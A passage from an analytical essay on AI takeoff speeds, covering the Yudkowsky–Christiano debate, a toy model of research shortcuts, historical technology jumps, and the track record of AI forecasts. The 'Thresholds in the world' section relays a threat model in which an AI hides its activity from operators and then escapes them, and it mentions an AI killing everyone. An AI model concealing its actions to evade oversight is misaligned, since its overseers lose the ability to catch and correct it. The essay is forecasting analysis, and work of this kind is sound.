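If a project needs eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for experiments, *p* is 0.8, and faster thinking can never make the project more than five times faster, because the two years of waiting remain. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would finish the thinking in about a month. A shortcut that doubled the AI's speed again would save two weeks. One unforeseen two-year experiment that nobody could run alongside the others would raise the project's minimum length from two years to four.

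In a project like this, the better the AI already is at thinking, the less it gains from further surprise improvements in its thinking, while surprises in the slow steps still delay the project as much as before. The exception is a shortcut that removes a slow step, such as a simulation accurate enough to replace an experiment. Such a shortcut would save more time than any further increase in thinking speed.

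Economists call the slow steps weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices at enormous speed but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that economic growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines' productivity on individual tasks has historically grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of human labour. The gain from automation comes mainly from shifting more tasks to machines, because machines improve faster.

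A large improvement to one part of an AI system can improve the whole system much less. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose total compute is the sum of what its two processes use. If both use the same amount and AI cuts one's use by a factor of a thousand, the total falls by only about half. Some components also have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

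Chan and colleagues list four things that could hold back an acceleration of AI research: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time. They think AI might overcome all four, though they describe the evidence as mixed. For example, developers might avoid waiting for a long new training run by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. Step 3 depends on this kind of discovery, which would make a requirement optional.

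But people drew up this list of obstacles from what they already know, just as they do with lists of mechanisms. Anyone who expects the lists of mechanisms to be incomplete should expect the list of obstacles to be incomplete too.

### The duller route

In a 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed about the direction in which unknown factors shift outcomes. Ngo said that Yudkowsky's early writing on recursive self-improvement relied too heavily on a powerful abstraction and paid too little attention to how messy such abstractions become in the real world. Yudkowsky replied that this truism "tells you very little of itself" unless you can predict the direction in which the messiness will shift things. Ngo answered that it predictably shifts them "away from the applicability of the high-level abstraction".

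Ngo's answer is plausible, but reality can depart from a theory of fast self-improvement without progress being slower. AI can also improve quickly for some other reason, which Yudkowsky admitted had happened to him.

He explained his mistake with what he calls the Law of Earlier Failure. People like to imagine failing at the interesting part of a problem, but they usually fail earlier, at one of many boring points. A company may worry about how its app will cope with a million users and then fail because it cannot hire enough programmers to build it.

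In 2008 Yudkowsky concentrated on self-improvement because it was his strongest reply to Hanson's doubts about rapid progress. He overlooked the possibility that AI could advance rapidly "in a more boring way", because running AI systems on far more hardware simply worked. His example was somebody using 10,000 of Google's AI chips on a problem and making progress. Ngo remarked that this looked more like an earlier success, and Yudkowsky replied that it was an earlier failure of Hanson's arguments.

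This episode is some evidence for step 3. The unforeseen development added a way to reach powerful AI without self-improvement, and progress exceeded the expectations of someone who already expected surprises. But people, rather than a smarter mind, found the shortcut, and it used more computing power, the most familiar of the known mechanisms. A forecaster could have come closer by taking hardware trends more seriously, without any allowance for "magic".

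Ngo also concluded that an argument about self-improvement can be correct and still give a bad forecast if it rests on the unstated assumption that nothing else will happen first. Yudkowsky accepted that people should state such assumptions explicitly, but maintained that his arguments had always been about how far AI could go beyond human ability, not how it would reach that level.

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky warned people who hoped that some unknown development would make advanced AI safe, and his warning also bears on his own argument. He said it is reasonable to suspect that another surprising revolution will come before AI matches people in general ability, but much more questionable to expect a particular revolution with particular miraculous benefits. He called that "conjuring expected good from nowhere", like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball comes up 37.

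Whether the warning applies to "magic" depends on whether the AI can choose among routes. The 2008 post names no particular invention, so it avoids the warning in that respect. But it does predict that surprises will speed up the AI's progress, and a critic can fairly ask why. If the AI can choose among routes, the prediction is justified because the AI can pick the faster ones. If progress instead depends on a series of steps that the AI must complete and cannot hurry, that justification is missing and the warning applies in full.

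A consistent estimate also counts the surprises that could help people trying to make AI safe. They too choose among routes and can discard the ones that fail. If unknown shortcuts are a reason to expect an AI to achieve more, they are also a reason to expect these people to achieve more. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this. He put the chance that a "miracle" would save humanity below 10 percent, but said that much of his pessimism came from how unprepared people were to take advantage of one. That is a claim about who can make better use of a surprise, and it needs its own evidence.

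### Feats that did not arrive

The Victorians failed to foresee nanotechnology, but many people have also predicted things that did not happen. *Disappointment in the Future*, which Yudkowsky posted during his 2008 debate with Hanson, lists predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009. Kurzweil expected people to create most text by speaking to a computer, use telephones that translated between languages as they talked, and sit back on long journeys while an intelligent road guided the car.

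Yudkowsky told his readers not to conclude from Kurzweil's failed predictions that technological progress is naturally slow. He thought Kurzweil had added far more detail than anyone could know, which is a fair reading of a list that specified computers in rings and earrings. By the same reasoning, the developments that the Victorians failed to predict do not show that the future comes faster than people expect.

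People also disagreed about how badly Kurzweil had done. One reader counted 9 of 31 predictions as right on a generous reading and 2 on a strict one. Another counted 6 of 7 purely technical predictions as right, but only 5 of 24 that also depended on what people would want or pay for. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil himself judged 89 of the 108 predictions in his 1999 book "entirely correct". It called the scoring difficult and contentious. Yudkowsky had also posted the list a year before the deadline. A reader who returned to it in 2023 thought it was not bad, only about 20 years early.

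If that reader is right, Kurzweil foresaw many of the inventions but overestimated the pace, which is the opposite of the Victorians' mistake. For example, one reader in 2008 thought that accurate dictation software was already on sale but that most people still found a keyboard more useful. The invention had not brought the change Kurzweil expected, because that change also required people to want it.

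Both records are skewed. Yudkowsky's historical examples begin with feats that people eventually achieved or took seriously, much as Hirschman's sample favoured projects that recovered. Feats that people expected but never saw are easier to forget. Famous predictions are skewed in the opposite direction because, as another reader pointed out, publishers prefer exciting forecasts and so tend to pick forecasts of fast change. We can't use either record to estimate how often good surprises outnumber bad ones.

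Philosophers of science have a more careful version of the induction from the Victorians. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of fundamentally different theories that the evidence of their day already supported reasonably well. Such alternatives to today's best theories therefore probably exist too. Stanford answers the objection that today's theories are much more successful than the old ones by arguing that the pattern concerns scientists rather than theories, and that there is little reason to think today's scientists are more imaginative than the greatest of their predecessors.

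The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber object that scientific communities may have become better at thinking of missing alternatives even if individual scientists have not, because modern science is larger and better connected. Stanford answers that scientific institutions have become more conservative. Wealthy amateurs could once pursue any idea they liked, whereas professionals depend on colleagues to approve their grants and publications. In one experiment he cites, referees gave higher ratings to a paper's methods when its conclusions agreed with their presumed views.

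If Stanford is right, some alternatives remain undiscovered because people have had little reason to look for them, as with the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. An AI with no career to protect might look where people have not. But it might also pick up people's habits from their writing, which may be why Claude Mythos Preview was at first unwilling to work on AES.

Stanford's argument is a good reason to believe that forecasters' lists are incomplete, and Yudkowsky's critics have least reason to dispute that part of the induction. But we can't infer from it whether the missing items would help or hinder progress. Before Einstein, special relativity was an unconceived alternative to Newton's physics. It ruled out travel faster than light and revealed how much energy matter contains. Someone in 1900 who knew only that physics was about to change could not have predicted either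 result, or which of them would matter more to the technology of the next fifty years.

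## Whether the gains would come suddenly

Even if surprises speed up an AI's progress on balance, the gains could still arrive a little at a time. A sudden gain requires either many improvements close together or a few enormous ones.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks sudden gains are unlikely. He argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would still be very useful, so it would already have changed the world a great deal. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in defending gradual progress, though Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

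The objection applies to shortcuts. If a powerful AI could find a hundred of them, a slightly worse AI would already have found the easier ones, and its developers would have put them to use. The powerful AI would find only those that its predecessor had narrowly missed, so unfound shortcuts would not build up for it to use all at once.

Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards.

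In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question in a series of online chats. They agreed that an AI able to improve itself explosively in two hours would come after one that needed two years to do it. Christiano thought it would come years later. Yudkowsky did not accept that the gap would clearly exceed two years. If the gap were shorter than that, the faster AI could finish before the slower one.

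### A hundred shortcuts

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose there are 100 undiscovered shortcuts, each of which makes AI research 2 percent faster. Each shortcut has a difficulty between 1 and 100, and an AI finds every shortcut whose difficulty is no higher than its ability. Each new generation of AI raises ability by ten points.

If the difficulties are evenly spread, each generation finds ten shortcuts, which speed up research by about 22 percent (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). If all 100 difficulties instead lie between 61 and 70, the first six generations find no shortcuts and the seventh finds all of them, which makes research about 7.2 times faster (1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.2) in a single generation.

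Progress is fast in the even case too. If a generation takes a year of work at the original research speed, ten generations take 4.8 years instead of 10, and the last takes about two months. A forecaster who ignored the shortcuts would be wrong by more than five years, even though research never speeds up by more than 22 percent from one generation to the next. In the clustered case, the first seven generations take seven years and the last three take five months in total. The case with the sudden gain therefore finishes later, at 7.4 years, because developers have no shortcuts to help them during the first seven years.

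Smaller steps between generations make the jump look smoother. If each generation raised ability by one point instead of ten, and the clustered shortcuts were evenly spread between 61 and 70, ten would turn up with each generation. But if developers also produced generations ten times as often, research would still become seven times faster within about six months. How sudden the gains are depends on how tightly the difficulties cluster and how quickly ability rises through the cluster.

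Christiano in effect objects that tight clusters of shortcuts are rare when people are searching hard. Shortcuts could still accumulate where nobody is searching, as with the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, or where many of them depend on the same missing skill. Christiano also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and one day changed their minds.

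### Precursors and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first but denied that it would have nearly as much effect. He argued that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the impact. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency that used 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and carried 10 percent as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower.

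These examples show that a technology can start working abruptly. They are less convincing as evidence that its impact comes abruptly, because the first working versions did not matter much. Bitcoin was still small and hard to use in 2010, and Christiano pointed out that the Wrights' aeroplane had to improve a lot before it was important. Steam engines pumped water for decades before anyone built one that could move its own weight. The atomic bomb fits Yudkowsky's description better, and Christiano regarded it as the outer limit of what was plausible for AI.

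Yudkowsky's main example was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Alexander notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second eventually led to mathematics and spaceships. The second increase took only about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of AI's history since 1955 would be about one year, though Alexander calls this comparison forced.

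Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for usefulness. A talent for science or technology helped little with either in their surroundings, so evolution could go millions of years without a simple change that would have made them much better engineers. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they would make such a change as soon as they could. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but few companies that care about profit would have waited so long.

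The answer gives a reason why the human case might be unusual, but it depends on developers noticing the change. A participant in the discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* thought such changes probably existed, and said the real question was whether people would fail to find similar ones in AI. People failed to find the Transformer for years after ordinary graphics cards could have shown its advantage.

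Yudkowsky also replied that we can learn something about minds from the human case, whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet a brain shaped by making handaxes and outwitting other people could also design nuclear plants. So at least one small change in design brings ability in many fields at once. In the model's terms, such a change would supply a missing skill that puts a cluster of shortcuts within reach.

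Alexander decided not to rely much on the chimpanzee analogy. He thought Yudkowsky's position required a wide gap, in which AI helps a little with AI research, then stops becoming more helpful for a long time, and then becomes superintelligent. In human laboratories, interns can do much of the work on a project that still needs a brilliant professor, which suggests there is no such gap. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better AI already makes AI research somewhat more productive, by a growing amount. This is also evidence against a gap so far, though it cannot rule one out at a higher level of ability.

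### Thresholds in the world

Yudkowsky also replied that an AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its ability grows gradually. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators will do nothing forbidden, because they would catch it. An AI that is a few percent more able and can hide everything no longer has that reason to wait, so its behaviour changes completely.

Laws can have a similar effect. If regulators keep self-driving cars off the road, driving software barely changes the economy, however good it becomes. Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI powerful enough to ignore regulators killed everyone.

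*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that even an economy without such obstacles could fail Christiano's test while AI improved smoothly. Suppose AI produces 0.01 percent of world output and that amount grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent. Total output would then grow by about 3, 4, 11 and 78 percent in successive years, and by more than 400 percent in the fifth. Output would have risen by only about a quarter in the four years before its first one-year doubling began. By Christiano's definition this is not a slow takeoff, even though AI output grew at the same rate throughout.

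The choice of measure causes similar trouble with language models. Alexander reports that the GPT models mostly continued an earlier trend on a standard test of how well a program predicts text. Gwern replied that one cannot tell from the scores on this test, where lower is better, that a model scoring 0.80 will be useful when one scoring 0.90 is largely useless. Researchers could extrapolate the score, but not what a model with that score could do.

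Christiano responded by asking for a better measure. He offered to predict gradual change in revenue, the number of jobs AI does, or any other measurable effect Yudkowsky cared about. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because after the fact someone can always find a smooth curve underlying an abrupt event.

Thresholds are good evidence that people could experience a smooth improvement as a sudden change. They are weaker evidence for a sudden gain in ability, since the AI that escapes its operators' notice is only slightly better than the one before. The exception is a threshold in self-improvement, where a small rise in ability pushes the return factor *k* above 1. Even then, if *k* is barely above 1, a large effect takes many rounds, and if each round takes months, the result may look gradual.

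### Jumps in other technologies

Counting sudden gains in the history of other technologies is one way to judge how common they are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which is a jump of 95 years.

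AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many by asking on Facebook and Quora, and examined 38 trends. It called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Twelve of the trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump, and ten events caused all of these jumps. Because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, 32 percent is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts 12 of 50 technologies as having had a big discontinuity. It supposes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the rate 8 percent.

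*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) gives two averages that lead to very different expectations. A large, robust jump occurred in a given trend about once in a thousand years, but such jumps made up about 14 percent of all the progress. The second figure seems more relevant to takeoff, since takeoff would involve a great deal of progress in a short time. A forecaster who used the yearly rate for a three-year takeoff would get a probability of a large jump of about 0.3 percent, which is surely too low.

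The ten events had different causes, and few look like cases of a clever mind finding an unexpected method. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, apparently because he thought a giant ship was a good idea, but it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile. It was inaccurate and had a small payload, so others may have been able to build such a gun earlier but not wanted one.

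Aeroplanes improved smoothly and then crossed a threshold. They grew faster for years after 1903, but could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two pilots did so in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Anyone who had followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted this jump in the speed of crossing.

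Atomic bombs and high-temperature superconductors are closer to what the argument from "magic" predicts, because both depended on surprising physics. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But they were not clearly a cheaper way to destroy things, so there may have been no jump in cost-effectiveness.

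Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. By 1986 the accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero. That year, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. The material was a surprise, but its temperature was not far above the trend. A year later, a related ceramic worked above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate. The slightly worse precursor that Christiano expects did exist in this case, but it came only a year earlier, which left people little time to prepare.

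The size of a jump also depends on the curve a forecaster expected. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend. But warships had been growing along a curve that steepened towards infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. Likewise, a forecaster who expects AI progress to accelerate will find fewer sudden gains than one who expects a steady rate.

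Grace found one pattern that supports Christiano's view. Features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, had 4.6 jumps per trend on average, counting small and doubtful ones, while all other measures had 0.7. People who buy a ship care about more than its size, so designers can leave size alone for a long time and then change it a lot. Developers care directly about how capable their AI is, so they should leave fewer large improvements unmade. Grace did not test whether trends are smoother when more people work on them.

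A second pattern favours Yudkowsky. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, people who see a sudden gain should expect fast progress to continue.

### AlphaGo and the trend in Go

The AI Impacts survey included two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither had a jump of even ten years' progress. Whether Go had one is disputed. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. When DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend.

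Earlier forecasts gave him some support. In 2014 Bostrom noted that Go programs were gaining about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years later. But in 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in similar data and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was only a year too early.

The data are also hard to compare. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that the programs ran on very different machines. At an event in November 2014, the programs ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui. Part of the improvement came from DeepMind's willingness to spend more.

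Christiano estimated the size of the jump during the 2021 debate. Programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year, and he put AlphaGo's strongest successor about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He lowered this to about ten years to account for extra hardware and for ratings that programs earned by playing against themselves. By AI Impacts' standard, ten years is on the border of a moderate jump and a tenth of the way to a large one.

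Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen a measure in hindsight to make progress in Go look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014. He attributed the jump to how little effort people had put into Go before DeepMind assembled a large team, and expected fewer such jumps in fields where companies already spend billions.

Alexander quotes a different objection by Gwern, who wrote that the older search methods had stalled and never came close to human champions by themselves. On this view, progress comes from a series of methods that each improve quickly and then level off, so a trend continues only if someone finds the next method in time. That seems right, and it makes the smoothness of past trends less reassuring, but it doesn't show that the next method will bring a larger jump than the last.

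The jump in Go was also short compared with the progress before it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) found that programs took more than 30 years to get from human beginner level to superhuman play.

### One large innovation and many small ones

The argument requires shortcuts to cluster in AI research, and the field's recent history is more uneven than Christiano's picture suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements they tested had each saved less than half the computation. They also compared Transformers with LSTMs, using models with up to 29 million parameters, and extended the comparison to the much larger models of 2023.

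Gundlach and colleagues estimate that language models became about 3,360 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, which is 72 percent of the progress on a logarithmic scale. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text accounts for another factor of 3.7. The other changes they counted together account for a factor of only 2.6. They conclude that algorithmic progress looks "more punctuated than smooth", with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design.

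One innovation therefore contributed a far larger share than the 14 percent that large jumps contributed across AI Impacts' trends. Whether the gain was sudden depends on the rate of progress it is compared with. At the amounts of computation used in 2017, the Transformer improved efficiency about 77-fold, which equals about six years of progress at the average rate for 2012 to 2023. But the Transformer itself produced most of that average. Without it, efficiency would have grown by only about 23 percent a year, and a 77-fold gain would equal about 21 years of progress.

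The figures depend on that extension to larger models, and they leave out some sources of progress. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on training data, which might account for another factor of up to three, and their total is well below an earlier estimate of 22,000. If many small improvements make up the difference, progress was less concentrated than they found. Their study also stops in 2023. They cite an estimate that training models to reason at length before answering brought the same gain as using ten times more training computation, which would be another large innovation.

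The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also suggest a correction to the model of 100 shortcuts, which assumed that every shortcut helps as much in combination as it does alone. Together, the improvements they tested raised efficiency 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7-fold. If the 100 shortcuts overlapped to the same degree, finding them all at once would make research about 3.8 times faster instead of 7.2.

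A shortage of chips could make the rest of the jump more gradual, because some innovations, like the Transformer, help more in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise ability only up to a limit set by the available training computation. In that case, an AI that found a hundred better algorithms in a week would have to wait for more chips to get the full benefit, and ability would rise no faster than the supply of chips.

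The same dependence could also leave better algorithms undiscovered until several have accumulated. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might perform worse than existing ones in small runs but better in large ones, so researchers who test ideas in small runs would reject them. A developer who suddenly got far more computation could then find several at once. If computation keeps growing steadily, developers would more likely find them one after another.

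Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for why the largest gains needed large runs. Developers had more and more chips, so they looked for algorithms that made good use of them. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips might instead look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as university laboratories do to some extent today. Companies with growing budgets have had less reason to look for these algorithms, so more of the easy ones may be left to find.

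## How forecasts have missed and how to allow for the unforeseen

If forecasts based on known methods tend to be too low, most old forecasts of AI should have underestimated progress. By late 2026, enough of their target dates have passed to check this. The check is imperfect because people rather than smarter minds did most of the work behind the progress so far, but forecasters have little other evidence for how much to allow for the unforeseen.

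Expert judgement and trend extrapolation can fail in different ways. An expert who gives an event an 8 percent chance relies on an opinion about how the world works, while someone can extend a line on a graph without any opinion about what will keep it rising. The complaint that extrapolation underestimates progress applies to the second method, but the best-known bet on AI progress pitted one person's judgement against another's.

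### A gold medal by 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which high school students write proofs for six problems. About one contestant in twelve wins gold, which usually requires full marks on five problems. In November 2021, while debating takeoff, Christiano and Yudkowsky each estimated the chance that an AI would win gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Christiano said 8 percent and Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent.

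In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) published the terms of the bet and what he would conclude if he lost. An AI winning a gold medal would perhaps raise his probability of a hard (fast and abrupt) takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. He would also take it as some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and as a sign that his own error bars were too narrow.

To raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, Christiano had to think a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming than if it wasn't. Since he gave gold 8 percent overall, that works out to about 13 percent with a hard takeoff coming and about 6 percent without one. By the same arithmetic, four contests without a gold medal should have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only from 30 to about 28 percent.

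Christiano also said the bet offered little evidence about how well extending trends works, because AI olympiad scores had almost no trend to extend. He said the same about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving. He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

In July 2025, language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A public prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

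Christiano had set the stakes in bits. A forecaster earns one bit for having put twice as much probability as a rival on what actually happened. The two possible payoffs were

log₂(16/8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky for a gold medal, and

log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13, or about an eighth of a bit, to Christiano for none.

The payoffs are lopsided because both men thought gold unlikely. Even Yudkowsky gave it only a 16 percent chance, so the fact that it happened is some evidence that both were too cautious, and that Christiano was more so. Observers who had trusted the two equally would, after one bit of evidence, give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight. One reader thought this far too strong for a question on which neither had spent much effort, and would have shifted the weights by about 5 percent. Christiano agreed that a small update would be reasonable.

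### What the medal showed

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems with what AI could already do. Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team, gave difficulty ratings of 5 to 25 to the five problems that the models solved. He gave the sixth 50, a rating he had given to only two others since 2000, and no AI found the right answer. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and AlphaProof, an earlier Google system that only does mathematics, had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI concludes that the improvement was in reliability. The models could submit only one answer per problem, and they produced five proofs without a logical gap.

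That is a fair account of what happened between May and July 2025, but it doesn't make the 2021 forecast more accurate. Abilities that were already familiar by July 2025 had arrived sooner than Christiano thought likely.

Christiano did better with a side prediction, in which he gave an AI a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem. He had defined this as the sixth problem, or the third if the sixth was algebra and the third was combinatorics. In 2024 AlphaProof solved the sixth problem, which almost no human contestant managed. But the sixth was algebra and the third was combinatorics that year, so the third counted, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. AlphaProof also took days, far beyond the contest's time limit. In 2025 the sixth problem counted, and no AI solved it.

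A forecast made just before the contest shows how much the wording of a prediction can matter. Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70 percent chance of gold and a language model a 60 percent chance of solving three problems. It gave only a 5 percent chance that a language model would either find a creative solution or solve the third or sixth problem. The 5 percent event happened because the third problem was unusually easy that year and language models solved it. Epoch AI saw nothing creative in their solutions.

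One reader of Christiano's post, who had been on the jury of a harder contest, anticipated the AIs' 2025 score better than their method. The reader wrote in 2022 that a program built for the purpose might score 35 points on the 2015 paper without being anywhere near able to solve the sixth problem, in combinatorics. In 2025 the AIs scored 35 points by fully solving five problems, and the one they failed to solve was also a sixth problem in combinatorics. But the reader had pictured specialised solvers for geometry and equations, whereas the successful AIs were language models that wrote proofs in words.

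### Experts, superforecasters and a ruler

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks a much larger set of predictions, from a tournament the institute ran in 2022. The 169 participants were experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). By the time of the check, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group had put on what happened.

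| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' figure for olympiad gold is close to Christiano's. By the scoring Christiano used, Yudkowsky would have earned 2.8 bits against the superforecasters for his 16 percent. Better language models pushed up the results on all four questions, so the table is closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

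The tournament's forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also predicted that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 600,000. The actual amount was about 10,000 tonnes. Earlier forecasters of AI also overestimated progress, as when McCarthy and Michie lost their bet on computer chess.

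A habit of underestimating technology can't explain both sets of errors. One possible explanation is that progress in hydrogen and carbon capture mostly requires plants that somebody has to finance and build, while AI researchers had more options. But the institute did not test this, and people choosing a catch-all for AI can't safely assume that every surprise will be like those of 2022 to 2025.

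On the 38 questions overall, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules were hard to beat partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that did not occur. The comparison also pools all subjects, so extending the trend may have done worse on AI alone. Even so, the low AI forecasts came from people exercising judgement, which counts against blaming extrapolation for them.

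The institute also found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about catastrophes later in the century. Predicting the AI benchmarks correctly therefore doesn't show that a person has special insight into takeoff.

### A trend that got steeper

The best-known measure of AI capability comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR found that this time had been doubling about every seven months, or growing by a factor of about 3.3 each year.

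Progress soon outpaced the earlier trend. METR updated its estimates in early 2026, adding longer tasks and dropping flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently grown about tenfold a year. Over two years, that pace would multiply the length by 100, while the old trend would multiply it by about 11, so a forecast based on the old trend would be too low by a factor of about nine.

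But METR had already noted in 2025 that the pace might have risen in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. Tenfold growth in a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so a forecaster who extended the recent trend instead of the whole record would have been about right. In 2025 that meant trusting six data points. The error came from extending the longer record, which seemed safer.

The post on the update also predicts that the faster pace will be temporary. It links the pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies had been devoting a growing share of their computing power to it, and once that share is large it can't keep growing as fast. If this is right, a known method caused the acceleration, and forecasts that extend the faster pace will eventually be too high.

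Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR also sorted its tasks by how messy they were, meaning how closely they resembled real work. On the messier half, no model in the original data succeeded more than 30 percent of the time. Models have improved a great deal since, but someone who sees a steep line for tidy tasks and assumes the same progress on all work may still overestimate how much has changed.

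A trend can steepen even when none of its components speeds up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold early in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

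Suppose one company earns 10 units and triples its revenue each year, and another earns 1 unit and grows tenfold each year. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40, then 190, then 1,270, so the yearly growth factor rises from 3.6 to 4.8 to 6.7. A forecast that extends the total at its earlier growth rate falls further behind each year, though each company's growth rate is constant and nobody has invented anything. In this case, forecasting the two companies separately corrects the error without any allowance for "magic".

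### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct measurement of AI speeding up its own development. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

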